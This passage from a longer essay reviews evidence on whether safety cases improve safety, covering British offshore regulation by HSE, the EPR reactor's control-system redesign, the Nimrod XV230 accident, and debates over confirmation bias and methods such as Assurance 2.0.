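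Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine of the 45 people they invited. (An assurance case is like a safety case but may also cover other properties, such as security.) The nine worked on software for cars, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and included two assessors from an American federal agency. Three of them, including both software developers, said that writing the case made their teams think about safety more rigorously. A safety analyst said that writing down an argument makes you notice your assumptions and ask whether you have evidence for them.

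A larger number, seven of the nine, valued the safety case as a way of communicating. That fits the forecasting tournament, in which practice at explaining helped readers more than it helped the forecasters. Some worried that a manufacturer could overlook or leave out a hazard. Seven advised starting the case early in development, which Cheng and colleagues say the safety literature often recommends but companies rarely do. It's impossible to tell from nine volunteers, most of whom work with such arguments for a living, how common these experiences are.

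### Hospital teams without a regulator

A programme in British hospitals came closer to testing whether writing a safety case uncovers hazards. Between 2011 and 2016, teams at nine sites each chose a part of patient care, such as prescribing medicines to people admitted in an emergency. They mapped the steps, looked for ways each could go wrong, and wrote a safety case for the hospital's senior managers. No regulator would review it. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the teams' 13 safety cases and 143 interviews with team members, programme leaders and senior managers.

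The teams found hazards. Eleven of the safety cases gave the number of hazards, with a median of 22 and a range from 5 to 99. Some had been hidden until then. One team member who had worked in the hospital for years was surprised to learn what colleagues actually did. But no other teams examined the same care by a different method for comparison, and some senior managers thought the hospital's existing risk register did a very similar job.

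The teams were much better at describing dangers than at showing that they had dealt with them. None could claim unambiguously that its part of the hospital was safe, and none explicitly discussed whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable. The team that found 99 ways for care to fail reported that reliability was still unacceptably low and that only a radical redesign would be enough. Teams could sort out muddled responsibilities or poor communication between colleagues, but they couldn't hire more nurses or make incompatible computer systems work together, and often the hospital's board couldn't either. Managers also had to choose between hazards that a team had predicted and problems that had already hurt someone, and one manager compared the hospital to a council that waits for a death before paying for a pedestrian crossing.

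A safety case may not reveal every hazard. According to the researchers' observation notes, staff at one meeting discussed changes that would have been worth making, but didn't write some of them down because they were sure those were impossible, so a reader of the finished document couldn't have known about them.

Liberati and colleagues note that managers might have done more if a regulator had been able to act against them. But without a regulator, the teams were also free to report bad news, and one told its board outright that its processes were unsafe. An oil company that concluded a platform was unsafe could hardly expect HSE to accept its safety case, which gives it a strong reason to fix safety problems but also to avoid finding them.

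### Turning the claims into something testable

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) warn in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that safety cases could lose their legitimacy without better evidence. Their criticism comes from inside the field, since they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method for structuring safety arguments. They think the useful question is whether a safety case improves safety more than spending the same money and engineers' time on something else would. They see no point in testing whether it has any effect at all, since using up those resources is already an effect.

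Others had already tried to identify what safety cases are supposed to achieve. In *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, a 2015 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill collected twelve examples of how assurance cases are used. In a second report in 2017, they extracted seven claims from the literature and from interviews, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make it clearer who is responsible for what. Habli and colleagues consider these claims too broad to study. One is that assurance cases "are successful where suitable", which no result could disprove, because a supporter could always reply that a failed case had not been suitable.

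Graydon (2020) broke the claims into smaller hypotheses, each stating that one form of argument gives a particular person more of some benefit than an alternative does. For example, reviewers might find more missing hazards in a diagram of an argument than in the same argument written as prose, which an experimenter could test in an afternoon. Habli and colleagues object that a long list of such hypotheses doesn't provide an explanation. They also note that the hypotheses don't specify the type of system or the setting, which matter because a method that helps with a new kind of aircraft may be useless for a familiar one.

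Habli and colleagues want what they call process theories, which explain step by step how writing a safety case changes what people do. One such theory might be that the writers find contradictions in a design, and that this changes the designers' view of how safe it is, but only if the designers respect the writers enough to listen. Researchers could then look for the step that fails. Habli and colleagues want several competing theories, including some in which safety cases do harm.

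One proposed study would compare three ways to justify the safety of aircraft software. One group of engineers would write a structured safety case, with the argument drawn as a diagram. Another would keep a hazard log, a detailed table showing that every risk is low or tolerable. A third would produce the records required by DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard. The study would cover software that controls the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner and software that autonomously steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground.

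Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see how well the engineers understood how software failures could create hazards. Then they would count safety incidents caused by the software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggest testing two hypotheses, that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for the brakes and that it would reduce incidents for the self-steering aircraft. If both were true, regulators would have a reason to rely on established standards for familiar technology and to ask for safety cases for new technology.

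Habli and colleagues admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it. Five years of records might also contain too few incidents to show which method works better, just as decades without an oil platform disaster prove little. A cheaper experiment would give several teams the same design, with known hazards planted in it, and count how many each team found while writing a safety case, filling in a hazard log or working through a standard. This would measure directly how well teams find hazards, rather than rely on their own accounts, but it wouldn't show whether companies act on what they find.

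## What the regulator's review adds

HSE examined every offshore safety case before deciding whether to accept it, and it counted its formal objections. Its records are rare evidence of how much a reviewer can add to an argument a company has already written.

### How the offshore review worked

HSE's assessors read the company's case and usually raised concerns informally first. If that didn't settle a matter, they sent a formal query called an issue note, ranked by severity. HSE could not accept the case until the company had resolved every level 1 matter, and a level 2 matter might prevent acceptance. Assessors used level 3 notes to request information and level 4 notes to confirm progress. The company could reply with an explanation, more evidence, or a change to the installation. A case manager then recommended a decision to senior managers, who informed the company and the workforce's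 representatives. After acceptance, inspectors drew up a rolling three-year plan of what to check on that installation, based partly on weak points they had noticed in the case. Baily (1996), who worked on the assessments at HSE, describes these plans in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*.

By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent 588 queries at the two highest levels, including 13 at level 1, and had settled 545 of the 588. In a limited sample of cases, about 45% of queries concerned engineering, 40% the analysis of hazards and risks, and only 15% the management of safety. The small share for management is odd after Piper Alpha, where the permit system broke down between shifts. Perhaps inadequate equipment is easier to spot in a document than careless handovers are.

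In the same sample, about 10% of queries led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to how the company managed safety. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% ended when the company sent extra information. If the sample was typical, the 545 settled queries produced about 55 tangible improvements. HSE had finished assessing 92 existing installations by then, so the formal queries produced fewer than one improvement per installation on average. Informal discussions may have produced other, uncounted improvements.

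Some of the improvements were substantial. HSE listed 12 examples, with costs ranging from about £10,000 to about £8 million. They include these five:

| Installation | Issue raised by HSE | What the company did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Floating production platform | Catastrophic failure of the mooring system | Replaced six mooring lines |
| Drilling rig | Whether people could reach the rear lifeboats during a fire | Promised heat protection along the route |
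| Fixed platform | Emergency shutdown valve on a riser | Promised to modify or replace the riser |
| Drilling rig | Equipment for removing gas from drilling mud fell short of UK standards | Installed a new separator |
| Drilling rig | Failure to show that risks were tolerable, and no commitment to upgrading | Withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain |

An inspector with a list of standards could have caught the faulty separator without a safety case. But for the route to the lifeboats, someone had to imagine a fire on that particular rig and ask where people would run. HSE's figures don't show how many improvements were of each kind.

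Baily reports that HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline of 30 November 1995 and had refused none. The power to refuse may still have influenced companies. The owner of the withdrawn rig evidently expected a refusal, and HSE accepted many other cases only after the company had committed to a major programme of improvements.

The timing is less reassuring. HSE had accepted 89 of these cases by the end of March 1995 and accepted the other 136, or 60% of the total, in the eight months before the deadline. The assessors had presumably done much of the reading earlier. But any installation without an accepted case on 1 December would have had to stop work, even a producing oil platform, so the deadline put pressure on HSE as well as the companies.

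HSE often accepted a promise because there was no time to finish the work. Baily wrote in 1996 that companies were already reconsidering some of the promised measures as conditions in the industry changed, and inspectors had to judge technical arguments for cheaper or newer alternatives. He also warned that offshore practice could easily begin to differ from the accepted case. The consultants and onshore teams who had written the case were often no longer involved. Inspectors had already used their legal powers to make one company keep its promise to share information about controlling hazards.

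### Being questioned and expecting to be

HSE believed that the prospect of its questions might have done as much for safety as the questions themselves, because it gave companies a reason to propose improvements in advance. This is plausible and fits the experiments on people preparing to face an unknown listener, but it is hard to disprove. The review is clearly working if assessors obtain many changes, but HSE can explain a small number by saying that the companies prepared well. Assessors would also obtain few changes if they had missed most of the problems.

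HSE took 13 safety cases that gave figures for the risk before and after planned work, and calculated that expected deaths on those installations would fall from 4 a year to 1.19. This doesn't settle whether requiring safety cases improves safety. The companies and their contractors produced the underlying figures. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction, and their owners were modifying them partly for commercial reasons. The totals also combine the effects of measures that companies would have taken anyway, those they added because they expected scrutiny, and those that HSE asked for.

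To separate these, researchers would need companies that wrote similar analyses without expecting anyone to judge them. Since the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, American rules have required offshore operators to analyse their hazards, but no official has to accept the analysis. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, argues that many operators will do such an analysis properly only if a competent regulator is watching and judging it. He presents this as experience from around the world and cites no study that measured it. The British hospital teams found many hazards without answering to a regulator, though they had joined a programme set up for that purpose.

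A regulator could test this more cleanly by telling a random half of companies, before they start writing, that specialists will examine their chapter on fire in depth, and telling the rest the same about their chapter on collisions with ships. Engineers who didn't know which company had received which message could then grade both chapters. If the fire chapters were better among companies that expected questions about fire, the difference would measure the effect of expecting to be questioned.

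### A reactor design that changed under questioning

In one well-documented nuclear case, the regulator's questioning itself clearly changed a design. The EPR is a pressurised water reactor designed by the French company Areva. By 2009, construction was well advanced in Finland and France, and Areva and the French utility EDF were seeking approval for a British version from HSE, which then also regulated nuclear safety.

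A reactor has a control system, which runs it in normal conditions, and a safety system, which takes over in abnormal ones. If the same fault can disable both, the safety system may fail when it is needed. In April 2009 HSE sent EDF and Areva a detailed list of objections, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009). HSE considered the design too complex and the systems too closely connected. Less important systems could send instructions to the protection system, whereas British practice normally allowed messages only in the other direction. The control room also lacked manual controls and displays built to the highest safety class.

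HSE disputed the arithmetic too. EDF and Areva claimed that the main protection computer would fail once in 100,000 demands (10⁻⁵) and its computerised backup once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the two fail independently, both would fail once in a billion demands (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹).

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one demand in a million triggers a fault that disables both computers, the pair fails about once in a million demands, a thousand times as often as claimed, however reliable each computer is. HSE pointed out that the same company had originally developed both systems, and that nuclear standards normally allow no claim better than 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based system. At Sizewell B, a British reactor whose backup does not rely on a computer, the claimed failure probability for the two systems together was 10⁻⁷, a hundred times higher.

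French and Finnish regulators had raised similar concerns. On 2 November 2009 the three authorities published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They said the original design did not comply with the principle of independence, and that Areva and the companies planning to run the reactors had agreed to change it. World Nuclear News reported in *Focus on EPR's systems* that Areva responded that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR.

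World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* describes the changes to the British design. Messages between the safety and control systems would travel only from the more important systems to the less important ones. The control room would get a panel of the highest safety class, partly using simple hard-wired technology, and the remote shutdown station would get a similar one. Important control systems would meet a higher engineering standard. EDF and Areva also lowered their reliability claims for the two computer systems and made up the difference by adding a safety system that did not depend on computers. Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR clears UK I&C regulatory issue* reports that HSE closed the issue in November 2010, although some detailed work remained.

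EDF and Areva knew that experts would examine the design and had prepared a quantified argument for it, yet they submitted it with these weaknesses. So in this case the questioning produced the changes, and expecting it had not been enough. But this is one prominent case, and nobody knows whether the original design would ever have failed.

Unlike reviewers in a newer industry, these reviewers also had written principles on the independence of safety systems and a precedent to cite. The Finnish EPR already had a backup that did not use computers, which made it hard to argue that a British one was not reasonably practicable. A rule could have required such a backup from the start, but a rule-writer would have had more trouble anticipating every connection through which a minor system could interfere with the protection computer.

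The review came at a useful time, at least in Britain. With offshore platforms, HSE had found that detailed design cases almost inevitably arrived late, because the details emerge only as a project develops. For the EPR, it was willing to accept an outline of a solution by August 2009 and the detailed design later. World Nuclear News noted that redesigning the systems was harder for the reactors already under construction in Finland and France.

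### What a reviewer needs

The engineers who challenged the EPR had to understand computer reliability well enough to dispute the manufacturer's figures. Hopkins argues that reviewers of any safety case need enough expertise to talk as equals with the company's risk managers, and that regulators must pay much more than they traditionally have to employ such people. Without them, he warns, regulators can end up accepting safety cases without properly examining them.

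Reviewers also need the legal power to insist on good practice. Under ALARP, they can reject a method that falls short of it even if no specific rule forbids the method. Hopkins contrasts this with a dispute over BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion had killed 15 people in 2005. American officials wanted the refinery's existing relief valves to meet an industry standard. BP's lawyers replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice" and that most refineries didn't comply with it either.

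Independence is harder to secure because the people who know most about an industry usually work in it. HSE negotiated its assessment procedure with three employers' associations, and senior managers from both sides then met every two months. Baily credits the meetings with settling practical difficulties quickly. They probably also taught companies what assessors wanted to read, which is a drawback if people think hardest when they can't predict what their audience wants. A government that lacks experts can borrow them. The American aviation regulator delegated certification work to Boeing, and outside assessors now work inside some AI companies. However, borrowed reviewers may depend on the company they are judging.

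Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, argues that the British model would fail in the United States because it lacks these conditions. Steinzor, a law professor, was writing after Deepwater Horizon, when American officials were under pressure to adopt safety cases. At the end of 2010, the offshore regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. Steinzor thought that even a minimally effective safety case regime would need vastly more inspectors, and that Congress would not pay for them. The regulator also lacked independence. Until 2010, the same agency had promoted offshore energy, collected the revenue and regulated safety, and investigators had concluded that the industry had captured it.

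The British figures support her point about staffing. A specialised division of HSE took two years to work through 225 cases, and the Gulf had about sixteen times as many facilities. But the United States could start with the most dangerous operations, such as deepwater drilling, and leave the rest under ordinary rules.

Steinzor also objects to secrecy. Only the company, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives may read a whole British safety case, whereas American pollution permits are public. If the official reviewers are few or timid, secrecy prevents outsiders from catching what they miss. Publishing the cases, with sensitive details removed, would let outside engineers help review them.

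Steinzor's complaint that Britain tolerates too much risk is less convincing. She treats a limit of one death a year per 1,000 workers and a value of £1 million per life saved as levels at which a company may stop reducing risk. The first is only an upper limit, and ALARP can require a company to go much lower. Steinzor herself reports that, under the guidance, the cost of saving a life is generally measured against six times the £1 million value. Hopkins adds that HSE has since moved away from such calculations and relies more on good industry practice.

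Hopkins and Wilkinson both address Steinzor's main objection, though neither was replying to her, and they largely accept her premise. Hopkins says that American industry already had a framework for managing hazards and some participation by workers, two of the five things a safety case regime needs. It lacked the duty to convince a regulator, a regulator able to judge the case, and a general legal duty to reduce risk. He wants the United States to build what is missing. Steinzor expects that it never will, and would rather require the best available fail-safe equipment, backed by strong civil and criminal liability. She and Hopkins disagree mostly about American politics, and even that disagreement is small, since Hopkins describes the obstacles to reform as huge.

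The director of the American offshore regulator gave a different reason for limiting its involvement. Hopkins quotes him as saying in 2012, "We will do very few audits ourselves." He argued that companies that relied on the government would stop engaging with their own safety. HSE's theory is the opposite, that companies think harder because they expect an official to question them, but neither regulator offered measurements to support its view.

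Leveson warned about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Wilkinson replies that this is why Britain and Australia put so much weight on a rigorous challenge by the regulator, whose staff seem to have had higher status and pay than their American counterparts. However, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a contribution to a mailing list on system safety, objects that reviewers suffer from the same bias as the people who write the cases. A reviewer who starts by reading the company's list of hazards will probably find it harder to think of one that isn't there. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking some reviewers to write their own list before they open the safety case.

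### From documents to platforms

Under the 1992 regulations, companies had to resubmit each offshore safety case every three years, and HSE had to accept it again. Paterson explains that companies increasingly saw this as excessive bureaucracy and that each round seemed to improve safety less than the one before. One would expect such diminishing returns if much of the benefit came from the first structured look at the installation.

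Regulations made in 2005 ended the requirement to resubmit safety cases every three years. An accepted case now lasted for the life of the installation. The company had to review it thoroughly every five years, unless HSE directed otherwise, and needed fresh acceptance only for material changes. Inspectors could therefore spend less time rereading documents and more time checking whether the equipment worked. HSE also urged managers to take charge of risk assessment instead of leaving it to consultants. Steinzor regards the change as a loosening of the rules, and it did loosen the paperwork requirements.

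Evidence from the platforms suggests that inspection deserved the extra effort. Between 2000 and 2004, inspectors investigating oil and gas leaks became worried about the state of the equipment. HSE then organised inspections of about 100 installations and published the results in 2007. Paterson reports that the main structures and the equipment containing the oil and gas were reasonably well controlled, but that other pipes and valves were deteriorating. Some companies struggled to track which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. According to Steinzor, inspectors judged the plant to be in poor physical condition on more than half of the installations.

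An accepted safety case doesn't guarantee that safety equipment works. On an offshore platform, people shelter from a fire in a temporary refuge, and its ventilation system has to shut out smoke and gas. In the 1990s, HSE's assessors questioned the emergency power supply for one platform's ventilation system, and the company agreed to modify it. A decade later, inspectors tested such systems on installations that all needed an accepted safety case to operate, and 64% of the tests revealed some degree of failure.

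The inspectors also found that managers relied too heavily on written risk assessments to compensate for equipment in bad repair when they should have fixed it. Some companies used the same performance standards on every installation, even where the equipment differed.

Paterson takes the findings as a sign that a basically sound system needed better implementation, while Steinzor sees evidence that the system did not work. The inspections can't show who is right, because nobody inspected a similar group of platforms without safety cases. HSE's 2019 review, which relied mainly on opinions, didn't resolve the dispute either. The inspections do show that reviewers can accept an argument about a ventilation system without learning whether its dampers still close.

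## Safety cases written to confirm that a system is safe

On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod's safety case, completed by 2005, stated that a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment where the fire began. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator of British military flying, points out that the compartment had neither detection nor suppression.

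The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, which reported in October 2009. In his summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who produced it already believed the aircraft was safe, and they wrote the argument to support that belief.

### How the hazard arose

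The danger built up over about twenty years. In about 1969, the manufacturer, Hawker Siddeley, ran a duct carrying hot air for starting the engines through a compartment beside a fuel tank. In about 1979, its successor, British Aerospace, connected an extra air-conditioning system to the duct, so that hot air routinely flowed through it during flight. In about 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment. During refuelling, a valve just ahead of the compartment could release excess fuel, which could run back along the outside of the aircraft and seep through the joints into the compartment, where the pipes could be as hot as 400 degrees.

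Haddon-Cave concluded that an overflow of this kind was the most likely source of the fuel, with a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so nobody can be certain. If the fuel did come from an overflow, every part of the aircraft was working as designed, and better maintenance would not have prevented the fire. Someone had to notice that the design itself was dangerous, which is what a safety case is supposed to make people do.

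### How the safety case missed it

BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, did the first two phases of the work. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the Nimrod did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job. The review found that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry's team hadn't read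 them carefully and had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project.

The Ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

The safety case put the chance of a leaking fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, yet Nimrod couplings had leaked about 30 times in 1988. If the figure applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required about 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously. The case also wrongly stated that the hot duct was in use only while the engines started. Anyone who flew the aircraft could have corrected that, but none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base helped write the case, and very few knew it existed. The only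 computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site.

In November 2004, while the work was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". He said the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of successful flying.

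If a system has run for some period without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without one is only about 50% (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*). Thirty years of flying without a fire of this kind therefore supported roughly even odds of another thirty. Even that is too generous, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, and the aircraft were ageing.

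The process failed differently for the two possible sources of fuel. The writers listed a fire from the hot duct as a hazard, but nobody assessed it properly, even though leak records were available. They never identified the overflow from the valve, although earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further aft. Asking the crews might have fixed both problems. An adviser who read the reports could at least have asked why so many hazards were still open.

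Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This is believable for the hot duct, because the hazard was already on the list and the leak records contradicted its rating. It is less certain that a careful team would have thought of the overflow, since the investigators who found it knew where the fire had started.

### Whether the Nimrod was an exception

The Nimrod's safety case had no outside regulator like HSE. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, paid for the safety case, wrote part of it and decided whether it was good enough. Wilkinson therefore considers the Nimrod safety case a seriously flawed model and a poor basis for judging safety cases in the oil industry.

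Other industries had similar problems. In his speech, Haddon-Cave recalled evidence given to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The Military Aviation Authority's manual also lists faults that HSE had found in safety cases, including assertions in place of reasoning and failures to identify major hazards.

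*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose products caused a food poisoning outbreak. Food businesses must analyse their hazards and plan how to control them. The butcher's plan gave a physically impossible cooling speed for meat and left out bought-in products, whose mishandling caused the outbreak. Environmental health officers had inspected the business without spotting these faults. Outside inspection therefore doesn't solve the problem if inspectors don't check the document against the physical facts.

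Companies have ordinary reasons to write safety cases this way. If a company writes its case after finishing the design and discovers a serious problem, it has to pay for a redesign, restrict how people use the system, or write what Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, called an "apologetic safety case", which admits that something doesn't quite work but explains why that is acceptable. Consultants have their own incentives. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were often long to justify an invoice and tended to give the answer the customer wanted.

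### Leveson's objection and the replies

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. Engineers asked to make such an argument look for evidence to support it, and Leveson's warning about this confirmation bias applies even to careful engineers. In hazard analysis, they instead ask how the system could cause an accident.

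On the Nimrod, engineers who had to show that the compartment was protected from fire would look for insulation around the duct and a suppression system. If they instead had to explain how fuel could reach the duct, they would trace every nearby pipe and valve, including the valve that released fuel during refuelling. Leveson's concern also fits the defensive bolstering in the experiment on opinions.

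Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on experience. In one message in the *NYTimes* discussion on the system safety mailing list, she wrote that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because engineers don't choose which information to give the regulator. In another message there, she described a European regulator who said that the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so regulators accepted calculations of the risk. She asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer. She also reported that some American companies wanted safety cases because they hoped to escape the rigorous analysis that existing rules required.

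Wilkinson relies on the regulator to challenge the bias toward confirming that a system is safe. He also replies that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. This encourages the compliance mentality Cullen complained of, and thirty years of flying had much the same effect on the Nimrod team.

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, White (2014), an engineer who has written safety cases, recalls one that changed its author's mind. It concerned an emergency door release for a passenger train, which an official inquiry into a rail accident at Waterfall, Australia, had recommended fitting. White expected to show that the release made the train safer, but the evidence showed that it increased the overall risk and that removing or disabling it would make the train safer. This is a strong example in favour of safety cases, because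 having to justify the release exposed a fault in the inquiry's recommendation. But it is one engineer's recollection, and engineers who overlooked contrary evidence would have no such example to report.

White also argues that an engineer can ignore a bad test result under either kind of regulation, and that doing so is dishonest. That doesn't fully answer Leveson, because confirmation bias can affect honest people. An engineer who sincerely believes that an aircraft is safe may dismiss a leak report as a maintenance problem and see no reason to mention it.

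Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist whose message White was answering, doubted that safety cases create any special bias. Some companies, he wrote, submit the same arguments about the same equipment under both kinds of regulation, and the assessors he works with approach them the same way. In decades of teaching logic, he had not noticed bias systematically affecting how trained people judge arguments. He had found only one study on this, which he said supported his impression.

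Leveson's claim that a required process is immune to bias is too strong. Someone still has to judge whether a test result is good enough or a list of hazards is complete. Hazard analysis alone would not have saved the Nimrod, since its hazard list already included a fire from the duct. But a specific rule does leave less room for bias. If a rule had required a fire suppression system in every compartment that contained a hot duct and might contain fuel, an inspector could have opened the compartment and seen that it had none, however confident everyone was about the aircraft.

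Leveson also points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record and does not use safety cases. Wilkinson replies that the Navy can rely on prescriptive rules because it runs only a few classes of submarine, whereas oil platforms differ widely and belong to many companies. By the same reasoning, the Nimrod, a single type of aircraft flown by one air force, was better suited to prescriptive rules than most oil platforms are.

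Habli and colleagues want to improve safety cases, and they reject some common criticisms of them, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development. But they regard Leveson's point about the risk of confirmation bias as credible.

### Ways of making writers look for faults

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when properly used, but rename them "risk cases" to remind people that they were about managing risk, not assuming safety. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and keep them short and easy to understand. He agreed with researchers at York that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not. A writer can then report a problem without contradicting the document's overall conclusion.

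Short documents written by people who know the equipment would have helped with several of the errors in the Nimrod case, but changing the name doesn't require anyone to look for objections. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025), also at York, proposes a method that does. Each time the writers add a layer to the argument, they stop and list serious reasons why it might be wrong. They then respond to each objection by rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, or adding evidence. Some objections depend on what happens after the system enters service, so the writers may also need to specify training, checks or monitoring.

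His example is an insulin pump. The first version of the argument claims that the pump is adequately safe for routine use because its makers have controlled three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The writers then raise objections, four of which appear below beside similar errors in the Nimrod's safety case.

| Objection to the pump's safety case | How the writers respond | Similar error on the Nimrod |
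|---|---|---|
| The pump may differ from its design document | Show that qualified engineers wrote the document and others reviewed it | The case described a fire suppression system that did not exist |
| Users may not follow the guide | Train them and audit how they use the pump | The case said the hot duct was in use only during engine start |
| The list of hazards may be incomplete | Show that the search was thorough, and collect reports of new hazards | The case left out fuel released during refuelling |
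| Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions | Add allergy to the list, and argue that the risk is controlled | The case ignored records of frequent fuel leaks |

A fifth objection, that a user might modify the pump, fails because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of rejected objections so that reviewers can see why the writers dismissed them.

The method raises useful questions, but complacent writers could still answer them poorly. To show that the pump matches its design document, the writers rely on the qualifications of the people who wrote it. Taking apart a pump from the production line would be a better test. The Nimrod team could likewise have answered an objection about fuel leaks by pointing to its own estimate of one per million hours.

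Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stricter approach, Assurance 2.0, in which the conclusion of every step must be true if its supporting claims are true. The first argument about the insulin pump fails this test because controlling three hazards makes the pump safe only if there are no others. The writers must add a separate claim that they have identified every hazard and considered how hazards might combine. They must then support it, for example with evidence that they carefully used an accepted method of hazard analysis.

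Writers using Assurance 2.0 also record possible objections, which the method calls "defeaters", and show how they dealt with each one. They may leave some doubts unresolved, but must explain why those doubts wouldn't change the decision. For the pump, they might leave open the possibility of a very rare allergy if a reaction would be mild and easy to treat. The argument is finished when the writers are confident that no remaining doubt could reverse its conclusion.

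This would have made it harder to sign off the Nimrod's safety case with 40% of its hazards open, because someone would have had to explain why each one didn't matter. But a team could still state that its list is complete when it isn't. The approach also requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which is hard for a team to have when an old aircraft has been modified for decades.

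In both methods, the people who wrote the argument also do most of the criticising at first, though Hawkins adds an independent review later. In another message in the *NYTimes* discussion, the engineer Matthew Squair suggested turning the case into an argument that the system is unsafe. He wanted engineers to treat safety as a scientific hypothesis and challenge it with independent methods and evidence. For example, a critic of the insulin pump could collect injury reports from hospitals that used earlier models instead of checking the manufacturer's summary of them.

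Formal independence achieves little if the critic has no reason to find fault. QinetiQ was officially independent, yet it signed off reports it had not read. A manufacturer could base part of critics' pay on how many serious faults they find that a third party confirms, or a regulator could choose the critics and require the safety case to include their objections. Kelly pointed out that criticising a safety case takes different skills from writing one, and that organisations often overlook the need for good critics.

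### Whether the remedies find more faults

Nobody has shown that these methods make safety cases more accurate, and there is little research on whether safety cases work at all. In Hawkins's insulin pump illustration, the missing hazard was already known from earlier pumps.

Experiments on safety case arguments are rare. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, considers it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. He tested whether the notation used to write an argument influences its structure, but not whether reviewers notice its flaws. Haddon-Cave warned that elaborate diagrams can make readers too confident. An experiment could give reviewers safety cases with known errors, asking half of them to check whether the argument is sound and the other half to prove the system unsafe. If the second group found more of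 the real errors without raising many more false alarms, regulators would have an inexpensive way to improve their reviews.

The record of British military safety cases after 2009 is not encouraging. The Military Aviation Authority did not adopt the name "risk case", and its manual still defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe. When it commissioned a study of the problem that reported in 2016, the authority recognised that safety cases were "all too often" stores of evidence with no clear argument connecting them. Equipment teams still frequently led the work. Haddon-Cave had wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major role, so these findings may be better evidence of how hard his recommendations are to carry out than of whether they would work.

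## Whether accidents fell after the North Sea changed its rules

A safety case regime can prevent accidents even if some of its safety cases are as bad as the Nimrod's. The British North Sea is the natural place to check whether one has, because it is the success supporters cite most often and every installation there has needed an accepted safety case since the end of 1995.

### The estimate of a 70% fall in risk

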